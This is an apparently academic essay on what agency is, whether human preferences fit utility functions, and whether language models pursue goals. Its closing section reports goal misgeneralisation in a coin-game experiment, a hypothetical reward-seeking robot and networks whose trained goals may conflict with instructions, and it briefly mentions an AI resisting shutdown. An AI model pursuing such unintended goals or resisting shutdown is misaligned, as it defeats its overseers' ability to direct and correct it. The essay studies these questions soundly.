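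Some optimising systems can be divided into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the optimiser, and a tiny change to its memory could send the vase somewhere else. A tree can't be divided this way. It grows from a seed to full size and recovers if someone cuts off a branch, but no single part of it is the optimiser. Flint also declines to say whether the liver of a person who is earning money is an optimiser. The person couldn't earn anything without it, but the optimising belongs to the whole system, just as an orbit belongs to a planet and its star together.

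The observer still has to choose the target, however. Flint says that billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. This is right if the target is a particular arrangement of balls. But if the target is "every ball at rest", the table meets the definition, because friction stops the balls whatever their starting motion, even if someone moves one along the way, and states without any motion are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

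A review published with Flint's essay objects that an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, it argues, the risks from optimisation would include pandemics and runaway global warming. This is a good reason not to use Flint's definition as a definition of agency, and Flint doesn't use it that way. The essay counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, though, as the review notes, it doesn't explain what separates the two.

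### Four conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose three conditions that do separate agents from other things. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, divide the last of them in two, which gives four:

- individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings
- source of action: the system does things, and doesn't merely undergo them
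- normativity: the system has a goal or norm, so that what it does can succeed or fail
- adaptivity: the system adjusts what it does to what it senses, in pursuit of that goal.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three conditions to particular episodes, including these:

| Episode | Individual | Source of the activity | Serves its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water seeps into a cell and benefits it | yes | no | yes | no |
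| A mother cat warms her kitten | yes | no | yes | not the kitten |
| A person has a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| A bacterium swims towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The source of an action proved hard to define. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings, as a person does by diving off a cliff. Defining the source as whatever supplies the energy fails, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because the diver and a person who falls off the cliff move in nearly the same way once they are in the air.

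They also require an agent to create its own boundary and its own norms. A cell does both, because its chemistry keeps rebuilding the membrane around it, and it has to keep that chemistry going or die. They don't restrict agency to living things, but a thermostat would clearly fail. People built it and chose its setting, and it lasts just as long if the room is cold. A Go program would fail for the same reasons, however well it played.

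### One thermostat, several verdicts

Abel and colleagues argue that we must choose a standard before we can say whether a system meets any of the four conditions. They call the full set of these choices a reference frame. Their examples include the thermostat.

A thermostat's boundary could enclose only the switch, or the sensor and the heater as well. Suppose the sensor reads two degrees too high, so that a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 18. The thermostat is responding correctly to misleading information if the sensor is outside the boundary, but making a mistake if the sensor is inside. Similarly, when a learning program uses a neural network, an observer can count the whole network as part of the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is optimal.

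Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer considers. On a cold evening, an observer could say that the thermostat turned on the heater or that the cold did. Kenton and colleagues' causal test also depends on this choice, since its result for the thermostat changes when the graph includes the thermostat's designers.

Goals are even easier to assign. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A reward function that is always zero fits any behaviour. An observer who wants to exclude such goals needs a further principle, such as counting a goal only if it improves predictions. That principle might exclude the working thermostat too, since the observer can predict its behaviour just as well with a simple mechanical rule.

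The thermostat is adaptive only if a change in output is enough to count as adapting. Its output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same, so it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave for later work both a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof that agency depends on one.

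The argument about boundaries is the weakest of the four, because choosing a boundary is largely choosing which object to ask about. A car weighs more with luggage in it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The thermostat example supports their reply, because judgments about the thermostat's goal and adaptivity can change even when everyone agrees which object they are discussing. But they haven't shown that the choice of standard is arbitrary, as they also claim. Needing a standard doesn't make all standards equally good, and they suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames.

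### Reading beliefs into a counter

Researchers who study "as-if" agency ask when an observer can treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether it really is one. Biehl and Virgo's test for agency, described earlier, is an example. It builds on a 2021 proposal by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor that a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs only if those beliefs change as Bayes's rule requires.

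Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds one when a sensor registers a draught, and subtracts one when it doesn't. We could interpret the count as a belief about whether a window is open, if the sensor registers a draught 80 per cent of the time with the window open and 20 per cent with it shut. Each draught should then multiply the odds that the window is open by four, and each still reading should divide them by four. A count of 0 means even odds, 1 means 4 to 1, and 2 means 16 to 1, so the interpretation is consistent at every step. If the counter couldn't go above 3, the interpretation would fail, because another draught at 3 should multiply the odds by four again, but the count wouldn't change.

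The goal isn't unique, even though Biehl and Virgo also require the machine's actions to be optimal. Suppose the counter lights a lamp whenever the count is above 0. This is the best policy whether a false alarm is as bad as missing an open window or three times as bad, because the lamp only lights when the odds that the window is open are at least 4 to 1. The beliefs aren't unique either. If we suppose draughts occur 90 and 10 per cent of the time instead, a count of 1 means odds of 9 to 1. We could even say the counter has beliefs about a fan. Since the beliefs needn't be correct, we couldn't choose between these interpretations by looking around the room.

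McGregor and colleagues, who interpret behaviour without looking at internal states, found another way in which different beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot has to ring a doorbell at least once but can't hear it. There is a 90 per cent chance that only the left button works and a 10 per cent chance that only the right one does. The robot should press the left button and then the right, because the second press matters only if the left button doesn't work. On that second press, it acts as if it were sure that the right button works, though it has seen no evidence for this. An observer could attribute that certainty to it, or could say that it still thinks the left button probably works and cares only about ringing the bell at least once.

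They also prove that if a system's behaviour involves no randomness, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The observer can always say the system believes that any other action would make success impossible. For this reason, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who looks for behaviour that only an agent could produce. It is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, whose method tries to distinguish agents from non-agents by comparing how well and how simply two descriptions predict behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework can't yet determine which of several descriptions is better.

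### Agency as a property of the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject Abel and colleagues' view because it would make agency a property of a perspective and no longer an objective feature of a system. They instead sort systems by how they process information:

- Class I systems respond directly to their present input and have no memory.
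- Class II systems have a memory of past inputs, but a fixed rule for using it.
- Class III systems have a rule that itself changes as a result of what they have done.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. They simulated an example of each class. Their Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Given a regular signal, it settled into repeating the same pattern of responses. In a Class III version that adjusted its own sensitivity, the pattern kept drifting.

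These classes are useful for describing devices, but they also depend on a frame. In Kagan and colleagues' equations, a Class III system's next rule is a fixed function of its current rule and its last output, so if we count the rule as part of the memory, we can describe the same device as Class II. Their examples show a similar ambiguity. They list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, under Class II. They put recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, in Class III. But after training, the weights are fixed and only the memory changes, which fits Class II at least as well.

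Barandiaran and colleagues object to observer-dependent boundaries for a different reason. The observer is also an agent, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, a third would have to draw the second's, and so on without end. They think a living cell avoids this regress because it separates itself from its surroundings. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, adds that self-maintaining systems have their own form of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

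The regress argument isn't convincing, because observers can exist before anyone has drawn their boundaries. A geographer can decide where a mountain ends even if nobody has decided where the geographer ends. Self-maintenance is still a real difference between a cell and a thermostat, since a thermostat can't rebuild its own casing however an observer frames it. But it isn't the most important difference for AI risk, because a program could seize resources without being able to repair itself.

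Another way to reduce the observer's role is to find boundaries by calculation. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living things fit this description, since part of an animal is much rarer on its own than as part of a whole one. But Biehl notes that soap bubbles fit it too. The calculation is also infeasible for large systems without major approximations. The thesis does not define the pursuit of goals, so even if the method worked perfectly, it would identify only a system's boundaries.

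### Relative or arbitrary

Something can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h, their speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

Agency is like velocity in that, once someone has chosen a frame, the answer depends only on the facts. If adapting means changing the rule one follows, an ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt, whatever the observer prefers. But nobody has found a way to convert judgments about agency from one frame to another, as we can with velocities, and nobody can without a precise definition of a frame. So calling agency relative is reasonable, but comparing it to velocity makes the idea sound better developed than it is.

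Observers who use different frames should also agree about what a system will do. Someone who calls the thermostat an agent and someone who doesn't should both expect it to make a cold room colder if it is wired to an air conditioner. If they expect different things, at least one of them is wrong about the thermostat, and changing the definition of "agent" won't fix the mistake. Likewise, if they disagree about whether an AI system will resist being switched off, at least one of them is wrong about the system.

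A related claim is that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided and not just what interests us. Gold is a standard example, but weeds are not a natural kind. One argument for the claim draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity consists only of more basic facts, such as the continuity of someone's body and memories. Similarly, once we know how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and selects its actions, there may be no further fact about whether it is really an agent. People who overlook this can come to treat the utility maximiser as the only true agent and humans as poor copies of it, and then expect AI to develop towards that ideal.

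This conclusion depends on how strict the standard for a natural kind is. Biologists find species useful despite their blurred edges, and if species count as natural kinds, agents may well count too. Evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce systems that sense, act and pursue goals, so these features might go together for a reason. How reliably they go together matters more than the label, because it determines what we can infer from one feature about the others. A chess program can plan many moves ahead without doing anything to keep itself running, and bacteria maintain themselves without planning. So even if an AI system plans well and we call it an agent, we can't conclude from this alone that it will try to preserve itself.

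## Whether humans can be modelled as agents with objectives

People are clearly agents, but it is less clear whether they have objectives that someone else could write down, and this matters for alignment. In an assistance game, the machine tries to learn its user's utility function, which assumes that the user has one. Chatbot developers make a similar assumption when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to score well on it. The fitting produces a function even if the people didn't have one, so the model may end up pursuing a goal that nobody holds.

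### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a test of the independence axiom. The first choice is between two options:

- A: 100 million francs for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The second choice is between another two:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing
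- D: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. If both preferences are strict, there is no utility function for which both choices maximise expected utility. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of 100 million francs. Replacing this with an 89 per cent chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Expected utility maximisers ignore whatever two options have in common, so if they prefer A to B, they must prefer C to D.

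When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a similar pair of choices to 75 people in 1979, about 59 per cent answered in Allais's way. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and found the pattern fragile. It is most likely when the prizes are large and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the top one. These are some of the experiments Blavatskyy and colleagues collected:

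| Experiment | People | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, same prizes described in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small real prizes | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
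| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes, different odds | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The students' 92 per cent would be a good result for any theory of behaviour, but the Dutch public's 51 per cent is not, because people who answered both questions by tossing a coin would give consistent answers about half the time.

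The paradox is fragile, but people also violate the axioms in other ways. Choosing B and C violates independence just as much as choosing A and D, and over half of Baillon and colleagues' participants did so. Conlisk's two groups faced the same chances of the same prizes, so describing the gambles in steps should make no difference to an expected utility maximiser. Yet it raised the share of consistent answers from half to almost three-quarters.

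Some apparent violations of expected utility theory may only be random mistakes. For example, someone might choose first between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $40, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. The second choice has the same prizes with both chances divided by four, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers the $30 option in the first choice should prefer it in the second too. But the difference in expected utility between the options is only a quarter as large in the second choice, so a person who makes random mistakes will make more of them. They might take the $30 option 80 per cent of the time in the first choice and only 59 per cent in the second, even though their preferences are the same.

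*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore counts a violation only if most choices favour the safer option in one case and the riskier option in the other. It applies this test to 143 experiments gathered for *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022). In 41 per cent of them, people switched from the safer option to the riskier one when the chances shrank, and in 7 per cent they switched the other way. In a newer set of experiments with a wider range of prizes and odds, both figures were 10 per cent. So slips don't explain all the violations, but researchers have also tended to pick prizes and odds that produce violations.

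### Preferences that seem to run in a circle

Circular preferences like the fruit trader's are a more basic problem, and in 1969 Tversky reported finding them in people. He showed each person all ten possible pairs of five gambles, 20 times each. He counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of Preferences* that this way of counting can produce a circle where there is none. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. She always picks the place closer to her classroom, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking on any one day has no circle in it.

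But shifting preferences can't explain every pattern. If she chose the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, she would have to choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this stricter test to many existing datasets and found about as few violations as chance would produce. Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment also failed to find the pattern he reported, according to *Risky decision making*.

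Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, reopened the question by examining how long people took to choose. People usually decide slowly, and are most likely to make mistakes, when two options seem almost equally good. If someone quickly chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, that circle is therefore hard to explain as a mistake. In two existing datasets, people's majority choices formed a circle in about 21 and 15 per cent of the cases where they could have. All the decisions were quick in 54 per cent of the circles in the first dataset and 90 per cent in the second.

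Decision speed alone wouldn't identify the adviser, who might decide instantly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method that allows for shifting preferences as well as slips, and they report that a substantial number of circles remain. In the most common ones, people repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which takes them back to where they started.

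This is good evidence that some people have circular preferences about some gambles. But about four in five of the possible circles didn't occur, so a single ranking would still describe most of what these people chose. The adviser's case may matter more to anyone building a machine, because she has a perfectly good objective that a machine would get wrong if it ignored which day it was.

### How people work out each other's goals

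People seem to infer one another's goals much as Dennett's intentional stance suggests, by assuming that others are roughly rational. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested this with animations of an "alien" moving around a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 people saw part of the alien's path and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals.

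The researchers compared these ratings with a model that uses Bayes's rule to infer the goal from the path. The model assumes that the alien usually takes an efficient route, with some random errors. Suppose the alien walks around a wall that has a gap. If it would do so 60 per cent of the time when heading for goal A but only 5 per cent of the time when heading for goal B, which lies straight through the gap, the detour multiplies the odds in favour of A by 12. People reasoned similarly, judging B less likely after the detour if the wall had a gap than if it was solid.

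The best version of the model, which let the alien occasionally change its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. This was only slightly higher than the 0.96 for a crude rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. In the second experiment, another 16 people judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier in its path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

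The third experiment separated the two much more clearly. In it, 23 people saw several complete paths and predicted which route the alien would take from a new starting point. If the alien had kept going out of its way to pass through the same square, people inferred that it wanted to visit that square first. A model that allowed for such intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers, compared with 0.54 for the crude rule.

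These experiments test what observers assume about agents, not whether people are rational. They give some indirect support to the approximate model, since an assumption that was usually wrong would be little help in predicting other people's behaviour. But walking to a visible goal is one of the easiest things people do. The assumption could work well there and fail for choices about pensions or diets.

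### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference. Given a policy and a model of the environment, it searches for a reward function that the policy would maximise.

A reward function that gives zero for every action in every situation fits any behaviour, because whatever the person does is then optimal. In the first papers on the method, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) and Pieter Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided this answer by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin, since the all-zero function gives a margin of zero.

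Other ambiguities are less serious. The unit of reward is arbitrary, like the unit of utility, and an observer can often tell two possible goals apart by changing the setting, as in the example of the mouse and its cheese.

These remedies assume that the person chooses well. Suppose Sam eats a slice of cake every evening. An observer who takes Sam to be rational will conclude that Sam wants cake. But Sam might be giving in to temptation every time, despite preferring not to eat it.

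### Four explanations of a slice of cake

How much can an observer learn without assuming that people are rational? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. At least four combinations produce Sam's behaviour:

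| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam wants cake | 1 | 0 | picks the higher reward |
| Sam hates cake | −1 | 0 | perversely picks the lower reward |
| Sam has no preference | 0 | 0 | eats cake whatever the rewards |
| Sam would rather not | 0 | 1 | picks the higher reward, except when tempted |

A machine trying to help would buy more cake under the first explanation, throw the cake away under the second, do nothing under the third and perhaps hide the cake under the fourth. Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, since it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

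The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and they argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying any planner to its reward function produces Sam's whole policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The first three explanations need only a few lines beyond the policy. For example, one can give a point for whatever the policy does and then pick the action with most points. They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
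3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing. So every sensible explanation has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and always acts against it.
4. A sensible explanation also has to say which of Sam's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain that information, so the sensible explanation is probably longer than the crude ones.

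The first three steps are proofs, provided that the programming language can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly. Step 4 is an informal argument. Part of the evidence for it is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky asked people which of Allais's choices were rational. Their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

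Watching Sam for longer doesn't help either, because the result holds even when the observer already knows what Sam would do in every situation. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits Sam's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The result is hard to dispute as a claim about what an observer can attribute to Sam from behaviour alone. Sam may still have an objective, and may know that they would rather not eat cake.

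### Ways to rule out the wrong explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where others are irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. Baker and colleagues' experiments suggest that one of these is that people mostly take efficient routes to their goals. This assumption rules out a perverse or indifferent Sam, but it also implies that Sam wants the cake. To conclude that Sam is giving in to temptation, an observer needs a further assumption about the mistakes people make.

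One source of such assumptions is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that assuming resource rationality could succeed where simplicity fails, partly because it gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. Sam's decision to leave the cake on the shelf when shopping calmly on Saturday would count for more than what Sam does when tired on Tuesday.

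Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that anyone could do this in practice. They also objected that it assumes humans have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't. That is a fair objection to explaining every bias as something that once helped our ancestors survive, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that people make fewer mistakes when they have time to think. Even so, no observation can show that Sam's calm choices reflect Sam's goals better than the tired ones do, so someone has to decide that they do.

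Another reply is to change the setting. An experimenter could offer Sam a cupboard with a time lock and see whether Sam puts the cake in it. If Sam does, that is good evidence that Sam eats cake out of temptation rather than a simple liking for it. But it doesn't rule out the exact opposite of the temptation explanation, which gives Sam the same policy and so predicts the same behaviour in every experiment. So experiments can't justify dismissing the absurd planners, though they are useful once an observer has dismissed them.

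Evidence other than choices has the same limitation. Response times can show how strongly Sam prefers one option, but someone who perversely picked the worse option would also be quick when the difference was large. Asking Sam tells us more, but only if we assume that Sam answers honestly. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. A brain, unlike a policy, contains only one planner, so studying it could in principle rule out planners that fit the behaviour but aren't the one in the brain. Researchers would still have to decide which brain activity represents a goal and which a mistake.

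A designer can exclude explanations such as Sam hating cake and perversely eating it, because nobody seriously believes them. The fourth explanation is the difficult one, because ordinary people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether a friend wants something or is making a mistake.

### People who make random mistakes

Most systems that learn from people use a simple assumption about error called Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option c is

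P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option.

Suppose tea has utility 2 for a customer and coffee has utility 1. With β = 1, the customer chooses tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 per cent. With β = 3, the probability is 95 per cent. A machine can also work backwards from a customer who chooses tea 73 times in 100 and infer that β times the difference in utility is about 1.

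We can infer from the customer's slips how much more they like tea. If they always chose tea, we could tell only which drink they prefer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators for this reason.

If people do make mistakes in this way, a wrong value of β may do little harm. A machine that assumes β = 2 will estimate that tea is better by 0.5 when the true figure is 1, but it will still correctly infer that the customer prefers tea. The error matters if the machine has to compare that 0.5 with something it has measured separately, such as the trouble of walking to another café.

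The assumed error rate also matters when there is little data. Suppose a tea drinker orders coffee by mistake on the first day, and the machine started out treating both preferences as equally likely. If it assumes that people order the wrong drink one time in ten, it will put the probability that the customer prefers coffee at 90 per cent. If it assumes one time in a thousand, it will put it at 99.9 per cent. This fits *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a learning program in small grid worlds generally did better when it slightly underestimated the demonstrator's rationality than when it overestimated it.

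Systematic mistakes do much more damage than random ones. If Sam eats cake on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the other, the formula with β = 1 rates cake about 2.2 higher than fruit, since ln 9 is about 2.2. If Sam would rather eat fruit, the machine has the preference backwards, and more evenings in the same pattern will make it more confident. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a general result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that, however much data there is, the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other.

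The model also doesn't describe limited thinking realistically. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, people could follow the formula exactly only if they knew the exact value of every option. All their errors would then come when they make the final choice, and none from forgetting an option or misjudging its consequences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on the same formula, with a single β for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for comparisons in which a bias has probably affected the rater's choice, so that they count for less. If raters tend to favour long answers, for example, a preference for the longer of two answers would be weaker evidence of quality. This is sensible, but the developer has to know which biases to look for, and a rater who wants more detail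 will make the same choice as one misled by length.

### Norms and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better models of error would leave a deeper problem, because a utility function is the wrong description of what people value. One of their reasons is that people's preferences are often incomplete, as experiments have confirmed. Another is that a reward for each step can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express this, but it is too flexible to learn from behaviour, because a function that rewards whatever the person did will always fit, as with Shah's twitching robot.

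Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that preferences come from values such as beauty, honesty or usefulness, which people apply when they rank films or jobs. A preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't include the reason, so a machine without information about the values behind it will predict badly how people would rank unfamiliar options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates each option separately by each value, then weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may leave some options unranked against each other.

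They also propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant that follows such standards wouldn't help its user to defraud a neighbour, whereas a machine that only maximised the user's satisfaction might.

This seems a better account of what we expect from a human assistant, but a good assistant still has to infer what people want, such as whether Sam would like cake. Learning a norm from behaviour is difficult in the same way as learning a preference, because people sometimes break norms and an observer has to tell when they do. The people affected could settle some of these questions openly by agreement, although they may disagree about the standards too.

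The best defence of the utility model is that it was only ever meant as an approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a basis for economics, and they accept that utility functions are useful for their compactness. A complete list of someone's past comparisons would describe that person more accurately, but would give little guidance about a new choice. Similarly, a satnav designed on the assumption that drivers want to arrive sooner is wrong for a driver who prefers the coast road, but it still helps most drivers most days. Even the driver who prefers the coast road loses little if the satnav offers a choice of routes.

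The strength of this defence depends on what the machine does with the function. Suggesting a route or a drink is low-risk, since the person can refuse and the choice resembles many earlier ones, but making large and unusual decisions on someone's behalf is much riskier. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the Allais pattern more often when the prizes were larger, with both real and hypothetical money, which gives some reason to think that the approximation gets worse as the stakes rise.

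## Whether language models pursue goals

Someone has usually written down a goal for a language model, but it is hard to tell whether the model pursues that goal, a different one or none. The answer depends on whether "language model" means a network that predicts text, the chat assistant that developers make from it, or a program that lets the assistant work on a computer for hours.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

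Developers first train a base model, which takes part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network to lower its average surprisal on human-written text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. As Levine explains, this average equals the KL divergence between human writing and the model's predictions, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The best possible base model would therefore give each continuation the same probability it has in human writing.

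Accurate prediction is the base model's given objective, and Dung thinks it is also the best objective to attribute to a language model. But a system can predict well without steering anything. The training text already exists, so no prediction can make the next sentence easier to predict. Suppose 10 per cent of stories with a certain opening continue with the alphabet and the rest with a conversation. The alphabet is much easier to predict, so a system that steered towards predictable text would recite it every time. An accurate predictor would give the alphabet a probability of 10 per cent, so drawing each token at random from its probabilities would produce the alphabet in about one story in ten.

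A base model can also encode much of what a text describes without encoding an aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mentions a small language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board that influenced its predictions. A program needs to keep track of the board both to win and to predict the next move, so the representation doesn't show that the model was trying to win.

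Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. According to Levine, they have recently added training to shape the model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems. Each training stage and each user request gives the model another objective.

Text prediction is a better guess at a base model's objective than at an assistant's. If a web page shows five people adding 17 and 25 and getting 43, a base model might well continue the page with another 43, but a good assistant asked for the sum will answer 42. An objective of being helpful predicts that answer better than an objective of imitating human writing. However, early assistants were poor at steering a conversation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* cites work from 2023 in which models neither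 aimed at an outcome over several turns nor asked clarifying questions.

In the third kind of system, a program carries out the assistant's commands, adds the results to the text the assistant reads, and prompts it for the next command, repeating this until the task is finished. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

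The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

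It is very useful to treat the task as the objective of a system like this. Someone who knows that an agent is fixing a program can predict that the program will probably work tomorrow, without predicting any of the hundreds of commands the agent will run. The system also represents its objective in a plain sense, because the instruction is in the text that the model reads at every step and helps produce each command.

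That objective belongs to the whole loop, as with Cotton-Barratt's planner and its separate written goal. The network inside the loop may also have acquired goals in training, and these might conflict with the instruction.

### Why the reward need not become the goal

Reward changes a program during training, but the finished program need not represent the reward or try to get it. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

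A very simple learner shows the difference. Suppose a household robot has one adjustable number, w, and picks up litter with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

At the start w is 0, so p is 50 per cent. Each time the robot picks up litter, its trainer gives it a reward, and a standard learning rule changes w by

reward × (1 − p).

After one reward of 1, w is 0.5 and p is 62 per cent. If the reward had been 3, w would be 1.5 and p would be 82 per cent. The trainer then stops giving rewards and switches off the learning rule. The robot keeps picking up litter just as often, because the formula for p contains w but not the reward.

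A more sophisticated robot could come to pursue reward. It might learn that rewards come from a button in the trainer's hand and choose actions by predicting whether the trainer will press it. If this strategy worked well in training, the learning rule would strengthen it too. So Turner's argument is compatible with a system that ends up seeking reward, but it means we need evidence about a particular system before saying that it does.

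Experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which Levine cites alongside Turner's essay, showed that a program can learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. In one experiment, the researchers trained a program to play a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles on the way. Goal misgeneralisation is the name for this kind of failure, in which a program keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar case with their maze of red doors.

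The coin experiment is good evidence that a reward can fail to determine the goal. It is weaker evidence that the program had some other goal, since a habit of running right would produce much the same behavior. Moving the end of the level to the left would help distinguish the two explanations.

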